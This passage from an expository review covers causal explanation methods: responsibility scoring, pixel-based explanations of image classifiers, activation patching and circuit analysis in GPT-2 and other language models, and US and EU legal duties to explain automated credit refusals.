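The user must also choose how to weight causes, witnesses and alternative values, and readers can mistake the effects of this choice for a discovery. In another puzzle, one enemy poisons a desert traveller's water and a second enemy shoots his canteen. If the traveller drank before the canteen emptied and the poison killed him, PCI gives the poisoner a score of 1/3 and the shooter 5/24. Urbaniak and colleagues then consider a poison that kills only 10% of the time, in a case where it did kill. The poisoner's score falls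 to 5/24, which they count as a success because a less reliable method should bring less responsibility.

However, they explain that the score falls because the new model has an extra variable, which records whether the poison worked. That variable is added to the possible witnesses, so the one witness set that fully reveals the poisoner's role makes up a smaller share of the draws. The poison's reliability doesn't affect the score, because the case already assumes that the poison worked. A poison that kills 99% of the time would also give a score of 5/24.

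Finally, sampling can miss rare dependencies. If only one witness set among 2ⁿ reveals a cause, finding it by uniform random draws takes about as many runs as trying them all. Sampling may work better on real models, because holding a variable fixed changes nothing if that variable plays no part in the case. If m of the n variables play no part, at least 2ᵐ witness sets work whenever one does. Urbaniak and colleagues leave open how often this makes sampling practical.

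### Explaining image classifiers

Image classifiers avoid many of these difficulties because their causal model is simple. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses one variable per pixel, for whether the pixel is visible or masked, and one variable for whether the network still gives the original label. An explanation is a smallest set of pixels that keeps the original label when other data replaces the rest of the image. This is a sufficient reason, except that it only has to hold for the chosen replacements, not for every possible image.

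Masking one pixel does not alter any other, so no witness is needed to hold the unmasked pixels at their actual values. The actual causes of a label are therefore the smallest sets of pixels whose masking changes it.

Their tool, ReX, searches for explanations by masking parts of the image and rerunning the network, without access to its internal workings. It guarantees that the pixels it returns are sufficient, but not that the set is as small as possible. On several standard photo collections and a set of partly hidden images, its explanations covered 3% to 5% of the image on average, less than those of the other black-box tools. For one photograph of a ladybug, less than 1% was enough. ReX took about as long as the fastest of the other black-box tools.

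A small explanation contains little irrelevant material, which helps in spotting a network that relies on the background, but it does not show that the rest of the image was irrelevant. In a made-up example, a photograph divided into 100 squares shows two ladybugs. The network needs three particular squares to recognise one ladybug and four others to recognise the other, and either ladybug is enough for the label. There are then two explanations, covering 3% and 4% of the image. A tool that returns only the smaller one does not reveal the other ladybug, and masking those three squares does not change the label.

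The actual causes show this redundancy, because changing the label requires masking a square from each ladybug. There are therefore 3 × 4 = 12 causes, each with two squares. All seven squares have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and the other 93 have none. A third ladybug that needs five squares would raise the number of causes to 60 and lower each square's degree to 1/3. Chockler and Halpern describe the same pattern with arsonists in a dry forest. If one match is enough to burn it down and two arsonists each drop one, the two matches together are the cause. With three arsonists, the cause is all three matches together.

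Sufficiency and causation correspond this closely only because the pixels do not affect one another. Chockler and Halpern give a small model in which a condition is sufficient for an outcome but is not part of any actual cause of it. In a lending version of their model, a default always triggers a warning flag, and the lender refuses anyone who has either the flag or a default without a flag. The default is a cause of the refusal by itself. The flag is enough to guarantee a refusal, but it is not part of any actual cause, because removing it leaves the default, which still leads to a refusal.

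Chockler and colleagues accept that independence may fail for networks that first identify concepts, such as wings or spots, and then use them to choose a label. Their model also treats the whole network as a single step from pixels to label, so it cannot detect preemption inside the network, where one group of components may keep another from acting.

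## Tracing interacting causes inside a neural network

Anyone with a copy of a network can also intervene on the steps between its input and its output. Most research of this kind is on transformers, the networks used in today's language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, each containing attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and a block of neurons called an MLP. Every component reads from a shared running total, the residual stream, and adds its output to it. The final total determines a score, called a logit, for each possible next word. A circuit is a subset of these components that accounts for most of the network's behaviour on a task.

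### Damaging a component and restoring it

Activation patching starts with two prompts, a normal one and a damaged version that lacks the information the task needs. The researcher runs the network on both, records what every component does, and then swaps one component's activity between the runs. The swap can go in either direction:

- **Noising.** Run the normal prompt, but give the component its activity from the damaged prompt. The effect is how far the output falls.
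- **Denoising.** Run the damaged prompt, but give the component its activity from the normal prompt. The effect is how far the output recovers.

Researchers have often read either number as the component's own contribution. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two numbers measure different things. Write Y(rest, part) for the output, where 1 means normal activity and 0 means damaged activity. Then

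noising = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)

denoising = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

noising − denoising = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0).

The right-hand side is the interaction between the component and the rest of the network, and it has the same form as the interaction between Ana's income and debt. The noising effect therefore equals the denoising effect plus the interaction. The table shows that this holds for a network with only two parts, where "the rest" is the other part.

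| How the parts combine | Noising | Denoising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND (both needed) | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| OR (either enough) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Sum (each adds 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The parallel program combines two tests with an OR, so either one is enough to refuse Ben. Noising default_test alone doesn't change the decision, because pair_test still triggers a refusal. Denoising default_test in an applicant with no problems is enough to cause a refusal.

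Transformers produce interactions because information can always bypass a component. Patching changes what the component adds to the residual stream, but the rest of the stream still carries information from the other prompt, and later layers respond to the total. Suppose the later layers squared that total. In the normal run, the component adds m and everything else adds b, and in the damaged run both add 0. The effect of noising is (m + b)² − b² = m² + 2mb, the effect of denoising is m², and the interaction is the difference, 2mb.

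The general formula has the same shape:

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B.

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in what bypasses it, and H̄ is the average curvature of the later layers. The interaction disappears if either change is zero or the later layers respond linearly over the relevant range. It tends to be small when the two prompts are very similar.

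Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in several models by each effect and compared the rankings.

| Task | Change in the damaged prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement | one word, singular or plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Picking a name | the names swap places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Picking a name | new names throughout | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
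| Picking a name | new names throughout | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Picking a later year | the year's last two digits become 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Picking a later year | the year's last two digits become 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The correlation between the two measures is only 0.10, so a head's importance by one measure barely predicts its importance by the other. Researchers often check circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from known programs, but these can hide the problem, because in 99 of 129 such programs the interaction was negligible for every component. A method can therefore do well on these programs and still give wrong results on a trained network.

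### The circuit that picks the right name

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads, usually gets this right. In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 of those heads. Their analysis became the standard test case for circuit research.

In rough outline, several early heads in the circuit detect that "John" appears twice. S-inhibition heads use this to make the name movers attend less to the repeated name, and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output. Two negative name movers shift the output towards the wrong name. Eight further heads, called backup name movers, clearly affected the output once Wang's team had knocked out the name movers. Researchers measure success by the margin, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one.

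Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched every head on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Their damaged prompts used new names with no repeats, so the early heads had nothing to detect. These are the average effects on the margin for six of the heads, with ranks out of 144:

| Head | Role | Denoising (rank) | Noising (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | +2.575 (1) | +0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
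| L9H6 | name mover | +1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| L5H5 | detects repetition | +0.020 (19) | +1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
| L3H0 | detects repetition | 0.000 (63) | +0.544 (5) | +0.544 |
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

Restoring L9H9 in a damaged run helps more than restoring any other head, but damaging it in a normal run lowers the margin only a little, because the margin depends on it much less when the other heads are working. L9H6 raises the margin in a damaged run but lowers it in a normal one. The heads that detect repetition show the opposite pattern to L9H9. Restoring one of them alone does almost nothing, because its signal has no effect unless later heads can use it, but damaging one interrupts a sequence of steps that the normal run depends on.

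Either ranking alone would leave out heads that the circuit needs, though neither is wrong. The top 26 heads by denoising exclude eight of the nine heads that detect repetition or feed that detection. Noising ranks L9H6, a main name mover, third from the bottom.

Larger groups of heads interact too. Damaging the circuit's 26 heads lowered the margin by 4.75, but damaging all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Damaging all the heads also lowered the margin less than damaging the circuit alone in 860 of the 1,000 individual pairs. The 118 heads outside the circuit explain the difference. They help while the circuit works, and damaging them then lowers the margin by 1.44. Once the circuit is damaged, they push the output towards the wrong name, so damaging them as well raises the margin by 1.08. As with groups of features, the effect of damaging a group of heads decomposes into one term per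 subset, so scores for single heads cannot predict such results.

### Why testing one component at a time misses causes

Mueller argued in 2024 that this kind of failure is systematic. Most methods test whether a component matters by changing it alone, which is the but-for test. If two neurons each push a third close to its maximum output, removing either one makes little difference, so a search through single neurons discards both. This can happen in many places in a network, since a layer contains thousands of neurons that act at the same time. People can also remove large parts of a trained network with little loss in performance, which suggests that redundancy is common.

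In Mueller's account of preemption, a search finds the main component but misses the backup, which has no effect until the main one is removed. This is true only if the backup compensates incompletely. If the backup compensates fully, removing the main component changes nothing, so the search misses that component too. Removing Ben's default likewise changes nothing under the sequential program.

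Testing every combination would solve the problem but is impossible in practice. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads, 487,344 groups of three, and more than 10⁴³ groups in all. Mueller recommends testing in both directions and counting a component as a cause if damaging it weakens the behaviour or activating it produces the behaviour. This works for a pure OR, because either part is enough to restore the output. However, it also counts components that are sufficient to restore the behaviour in a damaged network but make no difference in a normal one.

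Mueller also warns that dependence does not always carry through a series of arrows in a circuit diagram. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, an arrow from head A to head B and another from B to the output do not establish that the output depends on A.

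Mueller wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated strict overdetermination in a large language model, and it was unclear at the time how often it occurs. Components with similar functions often add to each other's effects. When they do, testing one component at a time still finds them but underestimates their effects. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later measured such a case in the GPT-2 circuit for picking a later year. Disabling one early MLP lowered the score by 0.374 and disabling another lowered it by 0.517, but disabling both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of 0.891.

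### Do backup heads take over?

The name-picking circuit seems to compensate when parts of it are removed. When Gong, Lu and colleagues removed its three name movers in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), the margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

The method identifies heads whose importance grows after a failure. It measures the effect of removing each head, both with the name movers present and with them gone, and ranks the heads by the increase. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. The result was also specific to the name movers. Removing other groups of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths lowered the figure to 40%, which is worse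 than chance.

To test whether the backups cause the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the backups at their outputs from the normal run, which is equivalent to holding a witness fixed. The margin fell by a further 0.57. It fell by 0.90 when they froze the eight heads that their method ranked highest. Freezing random heads lowered it by 0.27, though that figure varied a lot between runs. The repair therefore depends on these heads changing their outputs.

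Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, accept that removing a component changes other components' contributions, but deny that anything switches on. They think the apparent backups respond to the main component all the time by counteracting it. When the main signal weakens, they counteract it less, which looks like help.

To test this, they varied the signal gradually instead of deleting it. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two core neurons in each model that carried a little over half of the effect on the answer. They then set these neurons to a dose λ, where +1 is their normal activity, −1 is their activity on the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. Each later component's contribution should follow

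contribution = own + γλ.

A component with a negative γ is a counterweight. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted results at intermediate doses fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. If a component had switched on only after a failure, the results would have stayed flat and then risen.

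To show which experiments can distinguish these accounts, this example uses made-up numbers for a second head's contribution as the first head's signal weakens.

| Second head | Full signal | Half signal | No signal | Cost of freezing it after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady helper | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Switch | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Counterweight | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The freezing test rules out a steady helper, but it gives the same result for a switch and a counterweight. Comparing full signal with half signal distinguishes them, because at half signal the counterweight's contribution has already risen by 1, while the switch's has not changed. Gong and colleagues found that the backups' response grew as they removed more of the name movers, but a counterweight would also behave that way.

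In the name-picking circuit, Ahmad and colleagues report that seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed a straight line, all with negative slopes. This favours their account for those seven heads, but they tested the other models on only one task, and the line holds only within the naturally occurring range of activity. Their term can also mislead, because a head with a negative slope need not oppose the right answer. Gong and colleagues found that the backups as a group already contributed +0.57 to the margin in favour of the right name in the intact network, and that this rose to +1.68 without the name movers.

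Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the eight "backup" heads behave differently from one another. After damage to the name movers, the effect of one head grew from +0.05 to +0.31, which suggests a backup becoming active. The effect of another went from −0.36 to +0.24, as expected if it counterbalances the name movers. Three others that resemble name movers hardly responded. The label "backup" therefore seems to cover several kinds of behaviour.

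The dispute affects what an explanation of an ordinary answer should include. The explanation can leave out a dormant backup, which is like the sequential program's pair test, which never ran for Ben. A counterweight influences every answer, even when nothing has failed, so an explanation without it is incomplete.

### Separating AND, OR and additive links

Noising and denoising have opposite blind spots, so comparing their results can be useful. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) build one circuit with each method and compare the connections each finds.

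| Type of link | Noising finds it | Denoising finds it |
|---|---|---|
| AND | yes | no |
| OR | no | yes |
| Additive | yes | yes |

A connection that appears only in the noising circuit counts as AND, one that appears only in the denoising circuit as OR, and one that appears in both as additive.

This also explains why the same search can give different circuits on different runs. Suppose a program tests connections one by one and removes any that make no difference to the output. When it tests the first half of an OR, the second half still produces the output, so the program removes the first. The second half is now essential, so the program keeps it. If the program had tested the second half first, it would have kept the first half instead. Both circuits reproduce the network's behaviour, but each omits a cause that the network contains.

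Chen and colleagues added denoising to three existing search methods and tested them on three GPT-2 small tasks, including name-picking. Circuits from the combined method reproduced the network's behaviour about as well as noising circuits of the same size, and cutting them out of the network damaged that behaviour more. They were also more stable. For name-picking circuits of 5,000 connections, two runs of the noising method differed on average by about 15, 127 or 510 more connections than two runs of the combined method, depending on the search method.

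They also removed one or two connections leading into the same component. Removing one OR connection changed little, but this is partly true by construction, because noising had failed to find those connections. The more informative result is that removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two additive connections did clearly more damage than removing one. The OR connections mostly joined heads with the same job, and the AND connections joined heads with different jobs.

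The labels depend on both circuits having the same number of connections. If the noising circuit is larger, some additive links appear only there and are mislabeled as AND. Chen and colleagues chose equal sizes because this kept the mismatch acceptably small, but a network may not have as many AND links as OR links.

### Checking a particular pair of heads

Researchers can directly test whether two heads interact, but only by patching both at once. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, calculate how much single patches can miss. They consider a case where the true output is a cubic polynomial in the activity of two components, one of which feeds the other through a linear relationship. Patching the components one at a time determines at most 7 of the polynomial's 10 free coefficients, leaving at least 30% undetermined. With five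 components, single patches determine 16 of 56 coefficients, leaving 71.4% undetermined.

Kadu and colleagues tested whether changing an S-inhibition head alters the effect of forcing a name mover's output to a chosen value. This takes two runs that ordinary patching leaves out, one with both heads changed and one with the S-inhibition head changed while the name mover keeps its normal output. In a typical run the effect shifted by only 2.62% of its usual size, although the largest single shift was typically 17.4%. They also found small shifts in a replication with 24 new prompts and criteria registered in advance, but could not determine whether these were larger than the shifts for unrelated heads.

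This is compatible with the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found, because Kadu and colleagues fixed what the name mover wrote, whereas an S-inhibition head works by changing what the name mover attends to and therefore what it writes. The result from Kadu and colleagues shows that later layers add the two heads' outputs almost independently. When other heads are free to respond, the interaction can be large. For example, damaging one S-inhibition head halved the harm done by a negative name mover, from 1.25 to 0.62.

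### JuntaLearner

A search for unknown interactions has to test many sets of heads without testing every possible set. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) does this by adapting the sampling idea behind Probabilistic Causal Impact. The method damages a set of heads, holds some later heads at their normal activity as witnesses, and averages the effect over many such draws. In the name-picking circuit, noising gave the backups a score of 0.74 and the name movers 0.14. Adding witnesses reversed the order, with scores of 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the name movers.

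Scoring every head this way is slow on a large model, so their program, JuntaLearner, learns which sets are worth trying:

1. Give every head the same chance of selection.
2. Draw several sets of heads, damage each set, and pin a chosen share of the later heads as witnesses. That share can be zero.
3. Measure how far the right answer's lead falls, and raise the chances of heads that belong to damaging sets.
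4. Repeat with smaller and smaller sets. Large sets reveal effects that need several heads, and small ones show which members were responsible.
5. Rank the heads by the adjustments made along the way.

They tested it on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using five tasks for each model. Removal measures how much of the behaviour disappears when the circuit is damaged, and retention measures how much survives when everything else is damaged. Specificity is the removal score minus the average harm to other tasks. All three scores give extra weight to small circuits, and higher is better.

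| Method | Removal | Retention | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, settings tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Noising one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP, a fast approximation to noising | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| MAttr, trained to retain behaviour | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

JuntaLearner clearly beats the approximate methods, but with one setting per model it barely beats noising one head at a time. The tuned version does better partly because the researchers chose its settings separately for each task and each score. JuntaLearner's practical advantage is speed on large models. On Llama, it took 14 to 16 minutes for the slowest task, while noising every head took 97 minutes. On the two smaller models, it was slower than noising every head.

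Training on larger sets of heads first and then on smaller ones improved all three scores on every model compared with training on single heads throughout, so looking at heads together does help. Starting with even larger sets raised removal and specificity further but slightly lowered retention. The case for witnesses is weaker, because pinning all the available ones lowered every score on GPT-2 and Llama, and on Qwen it improved specificity but lowered removal and retention. Pinning witnesses resolves preemption in a small program whose steps are known, but in a trained network it can also hold back heads that were part of the normal mechanism.

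### An attribution graph for a medical question

These circuits all summarise a model's behaviour across many prompts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic instead traced single answers by the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a simpler replacement for the model's MLPs, made of features that people can often label and that are each active on few inputs. An attribution graph then shows which active features raised or lowered others on one prompt, and how they led to the next word.

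One prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. Asked which one further symptom to check for, the model suggested visual disturbances. In the graph, features for the pregnancy and the symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not mention. Those activated features for other signs of pre-eclampsia, including visual disturbances. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits those other disorders.

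This comes closer than an average circuit to explaining a particular answer, and the suppression experiment supports the main step. But the researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also don't explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens. In the name-picking circuit, that would leave out the main contribution of the S-inhibition heads, which is to change where the name movers attend.

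### From many prompts to one decision

A circuit found over many prompts describes what matters on average. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish the claim that changing a component alters behaviour across a set of prompts from the claim that it would have altered the answer to a particular prompt. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the second. Suppose one head produces the right answer on half of the prompts and another does so on the other half. Both belong to the circuit, each with an average effect of 1/2, but only one of them has an effect on any given prompt.

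Averages from real networks also hide a lot of variation. For 22 of the 26 heads in the name-picking circuit, the denoising effect varied between prompts by more than the size of its average. The strongest name mover's noising effect averaged 0.294, but the published confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.6, so damaging that head probably helped on many prompts. These prompts all came from a few templates, and a circuit for loan applications or medical notes would have to cover far more varied text.

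A researcher with access to the network can rerun the same prompt with one component changed and see whether the answer changes. Mueller counts this easy access to counterfactuals as an advantage of studying networks. Joshi and colleagues consider claims about single cases largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, but that seems too pessimistic for a question this narrow. It is much harder to verify what the component represents. Changing a feature labelled "pre-eclampsia" may alter the answer even if the label is wrong or covers only part of what the feature does.

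The circuit may also not be unique. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five Pythia models, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. Given a sequence such as A B C D followed by A B C, the model must continue with D. The circuits for common and rare words contained different connections, but the models may still handle both kinds of words the same way, since connections specific to one group of words also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

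Repeated searches with the same kind of words also gave different circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of them, the tests correctly found separate mechanisms. Their main result therefore suggests that a search picks, partly by chance, one of many circuits that do the same job. Two auditors could name different connections in the same model and both be right that their circuit reproduces its behaviour.

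They recommend keeping only the connections that appear in most of several searches. This makes a circuit a more reliable description of the task, but it can also discard alternative routes that the model used to produce a particular answer. To explain one decision, an auditor would have to treat the circuit's components as candidates, patch them on that input in both directions, and then patch likely backups together. The results would still depend on the damaged prompt, just as Ana's scores depended on her baseline.

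## Explanations in credit, medicine and other high-stakes decisions

An auditor with access to a network can change one component and rerun the network, but a refused applicant usually gets a letter. The law determines much of the letter's contents.

### What a US lender has to disclose

In the United States, Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and requires lenders to give the specific principal reasons for refusing credit. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant moved too recently. The Bureau doesn't require a particular number of reasons, but considers more than four unlikely to help.

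Under the interpretation, however, the lender may not omit a principal reason, even if its connection with repaying a loan is unclear, as with the age of a car. The lender must also name any factor that leads to automatic refusal, such as a past bankruptcy.

For scoring systems, the CFPB accepts two ways of choosing the reasons. Both select the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average for all applicants. In this made-up scorecard, an applicant needs 60 points and has 30.

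| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Average, everyone | Shortfall, just passed | Shortfall, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 16 | 35 | 6 | 25 |
| Debt | 15 | 30 | 32 | 15 | 17 |
| Time in job | 5 | 15 | 16 | 10 | 11 |

A lender that gives two reasons would name debt and time in the job under the first method, and income and debt under the second. Choosing between the two averages means choosing a baseline. When a scorecard only adds up points, a factor's shortfall from a group's average is its Shapley value with that group as the baseline, with the sign reversed.

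Both methods assume that each factor has its own points. The lending rule has no separate points for income, because a low income makes no difference to an applicant with low debt and no default. The CFPB also accepts other methods that give substantially similar results, but it is unclear what "similar" would mean for a model whose factors don't have their own points.

### Which US guidance is in force

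The CFPB once gave more detailed guidance on complex models. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even if their algorithms prevent them from identifying those reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told lenders not to tick the nearest reason on a standard form if it was inaccurate. For example, if an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably have to give details such as the type of shop, not just "purchasing history".

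Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with the circular that had set up the system of circulars, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. It did so mainly because it now prefers not to issue guidance. *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the CFPB's withdrawal notice, did not dispute what the documents said.

The National Consumer Law Center, a US advocacy group, points out that the withdrawals did not change any statute, regulation or official interpretation (NCLC, 2025). A lender that uses a complex model therefore still has to give accurate and specific reasons, but it can no longer rely on the CFPB's examples of what counts as specific enough.

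The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026. The amendments concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by the US Government Accountability Office. They took effect on 21 July, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The listed subjects do not include the duty to give reasons.

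*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a column in a mortgage trade magazine, describes a "Circular 2026-03" that the CFPB supposedly issued on 5 May 2026. The bureau's *Recent updates* page does not list it. This is weak evidence that the circular doesn't exist, because the page consists mostly of press releases and reports, but a new circular would also be a surprising departure from the policy behind the 2025 withdrawals. Liput's description closely matches Circular 2022-03, so the number and date may be mistakes. Without confirmation from the bureau, the document is not reliable enough to cite as law. Lenders must give applicants accurate reasons whether or not the new circular exists.

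### What European law requires

European law gives applicants a right to an explanation of how an automated decision used their data. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) clarified this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes how a phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

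The court held that the firm must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, adds that a detailed description of every step would also fail this test. The explanation is meant to let people contest the decision, so they must be able to understand it.

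The court also suggested telling people the extent to which different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. In the commentary, this is part of what the firm has to explain, but according to the CJEU's press release it only "could" be appropriate, so the ruling does not clearly require a counterfactual in every case.

A firm that considers the information a trade secret must give it to a court or supervisory authority, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot set a general rule denying customers access to trade secrets.

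Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right. A person who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, explains that the organisation using the system must provide this explanation, even if a human made the final decision. The right covers most of the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes credit scoring. A diagnostic model that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device falls under a different annex, so Article 86 does not cover it.

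In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems. For Annex III systems, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027. The amendment does not change Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so that article began to apply on the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026.

It is less clear whom the right protects so far. The amended Article 111 exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before Chapter III applied, unless their designs change significantly afterwards. If the relevant date is 2 December 2027, a literal reading exempts every credit model that private lenders use today from the whole Act. Article 86 would then have almost no practical effect on private lending until at least that date. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, since it would be odd for a right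 to start in 2026 if nobody could use it.

### What a truthful letter to Ben would contain

Ben's default was enough for a refusal, and so were his low income and high debt together. Each method supports a different letter.

| Method | What the lender could write |
|---|---|
| Shapley values | The main reason was your default, followed by your income and debt equally. |
| Interaction scores | Your default counted against you, and so did your low income combined with your high debt. The two overlapped. |
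| Counterfactual explanation | We would have approved you with no default and an adequate income. |
| Sufficient reasons | A recent default is enough for a refusal. So is low income with high debt. |
| Actual causes, if the program runs both tests | Your default and income jointly caused the refusal. So did your default and debt. |
| Actual causes, if the program stops at the default | Your default caused the refusal. |

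The letter based on sufficient reasons explains the rule most clearly. The first letter based on actual causes is correct by Halpern's definition but likely to mislead. Most people would take "jointly" to mean that the lender needed both problems to refuse Ben, whereas here it means that both would have to change for him to be approved.

US law lets lenders cite only factors they considered, so whether a letter complies also depends on the program. A letter based on Shapley values would give false reasons if the program stopped at the default. When a lender combines a scoring system with a staff member's judgement, the CFPB says the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. By the same logic, the sequential lender should name only the default, while the parallel lender should also mention income and debt, because Ben failed both of its tests. The same distinction would apply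 in Europe, where the question is which data the firm "actually applied".

But a lawful letter can still leave out what Ben most needs to know. Suppose the default belongs to another person with the same name. The sequential lender cites a recent default as the reason for refusing Ben, so he spends two months correcting the record and applies again. The lender now reads his income and debt for the first time and refuses him again. Both letters were accurate, but a counterfactual explanation would have shown him the first time that correcting the default would not be enough.

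That matters because the law has more than one purpose. According to the CFPB, notices exist to help expose discrimination and to let people correct mistakes or improve their credit. Exposing discrimination requires knowing what the lender acted on, which is a question about actual causes, while people who want to improve their credit need to know what would change the decision.

A ranked list cannot show whether Ana's income and debt led to the decision only together or whether either was enough, because each scores 1/2 in both cases.

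| The lender refuses anyone with | Shapley value of each problem | Problems Ben has to fix |
|---|---|---|
| At least one problem | 1/3 | 3 |
| At least two problems | 1/3 | 2 |
| All three problems | 1/3 | 1 |

The three problems have the same role in each rule, so every list is a three-way tie. Giving Ben the scores as well as the ranking would not help, because the scores are also the same. He would still not know whether he has to fix one problem or all three.

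US credit-reporting law makes this worse by requiring lenders to rank the factors behind a low credit score. When a lender bases a refusal on a credit score, it must also disclose the key factors that lowered the score, usually no more than four. The statute, which the CFPB quotes in a note to Circular 2023-03, requires the lender to list them by importance "based on their effect on the credit score", but two factors that lowered the score only in combination can't be ranked this way.

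A lender can avoid most of these problems by giving its reasons in full sentences. It could tell Ana that she was refused because her income was low and her debt high, and that either one alone would have been acceptable. The official interpretation neither requires nor forbids this, since lenders need not explain how a factor counted. Two sentences are enough for Ben, but explaining a decision from a model with dozens of overlapping groups would take far more than the four reasons that the CFPB considers useful.

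### When explanation methods disagree

Since the law allows various methods of selecting reasons, it matters how often they give different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied this in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists about what counts as a disagreement, and turned the answers into several measures. The simplest is the share of top features that two methods have in common:

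agreement = |top k of method A ∩ top k of method B| / k.

If two methods each name four features as reasons for a decision and share two of them, their agreement is 2/4, or 50%. Stricter measures count a shared feature only if both methods give it the same rank, the same sign, or both.

Researchers compared six explanation methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on criminal records, German credit applications, news articles and photographs. The methods often disagreed. Data scientists who were shown conflicting explanations of the same prediction had no principled way to decide which to rely on. Some preferred a method because of its theory or because it was newer, and others chose the explanation that matched their intuition.

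Choosing an explanation method because its results look sensible is risky, because explanations are most useful when a model does something unexpected. Doctors noticed that one model treated asthma as protective against death from pneumonia, and a method chosen this way would not have shown them that.

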